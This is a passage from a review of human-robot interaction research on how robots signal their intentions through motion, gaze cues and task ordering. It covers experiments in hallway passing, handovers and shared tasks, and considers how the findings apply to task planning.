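| The side that was already emerging | 1.63 seconds | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to choose | 1.16 seconds | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 seconds | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 seconds | 0.14 | 5.05 |
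| Its destination | 0.08 seconds | 0.09 | 4.62 |

The robot that showed its destination did no better than the one that signalled nothing. People already knew it was going to the other end, but not which side it would pass on.

People mostly passed on one particular side, so an explicable robot, which acts as people expect, would have done the same. The robot that signalled a randomly chosen side broke this convention about half the time, yet its encounters were resolved about a second earlier than those of the two robots that signalled no side and mostly ended up on the usual one. Signalling early apparently mattered more for coordination than following the convention. But people did not rate this robot as more competent than the one without signals, so a smooth pass may still not make a good impression.

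The robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, which probably accounts for part of the benefit, rather than the clarity of their signals. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) supports this interpretation. The 32 participants shared a painting task with a robot and rated the teamwork as more fluent when the robot adapted its movements to where they worked. The robot got in their way less when it adapted, and people can benefit from that without anticipating what the robot will do.

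Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45 new participants, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Their ratings no longer differed significantly between the robots, but passing was still resolved earlier with the two adaptive robots than with the one that signalled nothing (2.35 and 1.78 seconds against 0.81). In both experiments, the researchers added the measure of early passing after the fact and did not test whether people finished their work sooner. Participants set off when a gong sounded, which hid most of any time they might have saved.

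### From motion to task plans

Only the disaster-site and power-source studies involved both people and task plans. The tea-order and box studies concern arm motion, and the hallway study concerns driving. Their results carry over to task plans in one respect: a person whose work depends on the robot can start sooner if the robot's early behaviour shows what comes next. The tea-order experiment showed this for the path of an arm, and the power-source experiment showed it for the order of tasks.

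The size of the benefit measured for arm motion doesn't carry over to task planning. When a robot arm reaches for a cup, the person only has to guess which of a few cups it will take, while five tasks can be done in 120 orders. People can also judge the efficient path of an arm at a glance, so the robot and the person effectively share one model. None of the studies that measured time or success covered a case where their models differ.

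A motion lasts seconds, which leaves the robot little time to communicate its intention. A task plan may last minutes, so the robot can also announce what it will do by means other than the plan itself. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) reports that efficiency and predictability improved in a handover experiment when the robot showed its intention visually, which doesn't require a longer route.

A teammate who relies on such signals also loses time when the signals are wrong. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) put eyes or arrows on the display of an industrial robot arm and had people predict where the arm would move. Reliable eyes made their predictions faster. When the cue pointed to the wrong place, people responded more slowly for a while, and a second experiment gave the same result.

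The trust-aware robot could cause the same problem in a team when it switches from the plans people expect to its own. After weeks of deliveries to the front door, the workshop worker would already be clearing a space there when the robot turned towards the back.
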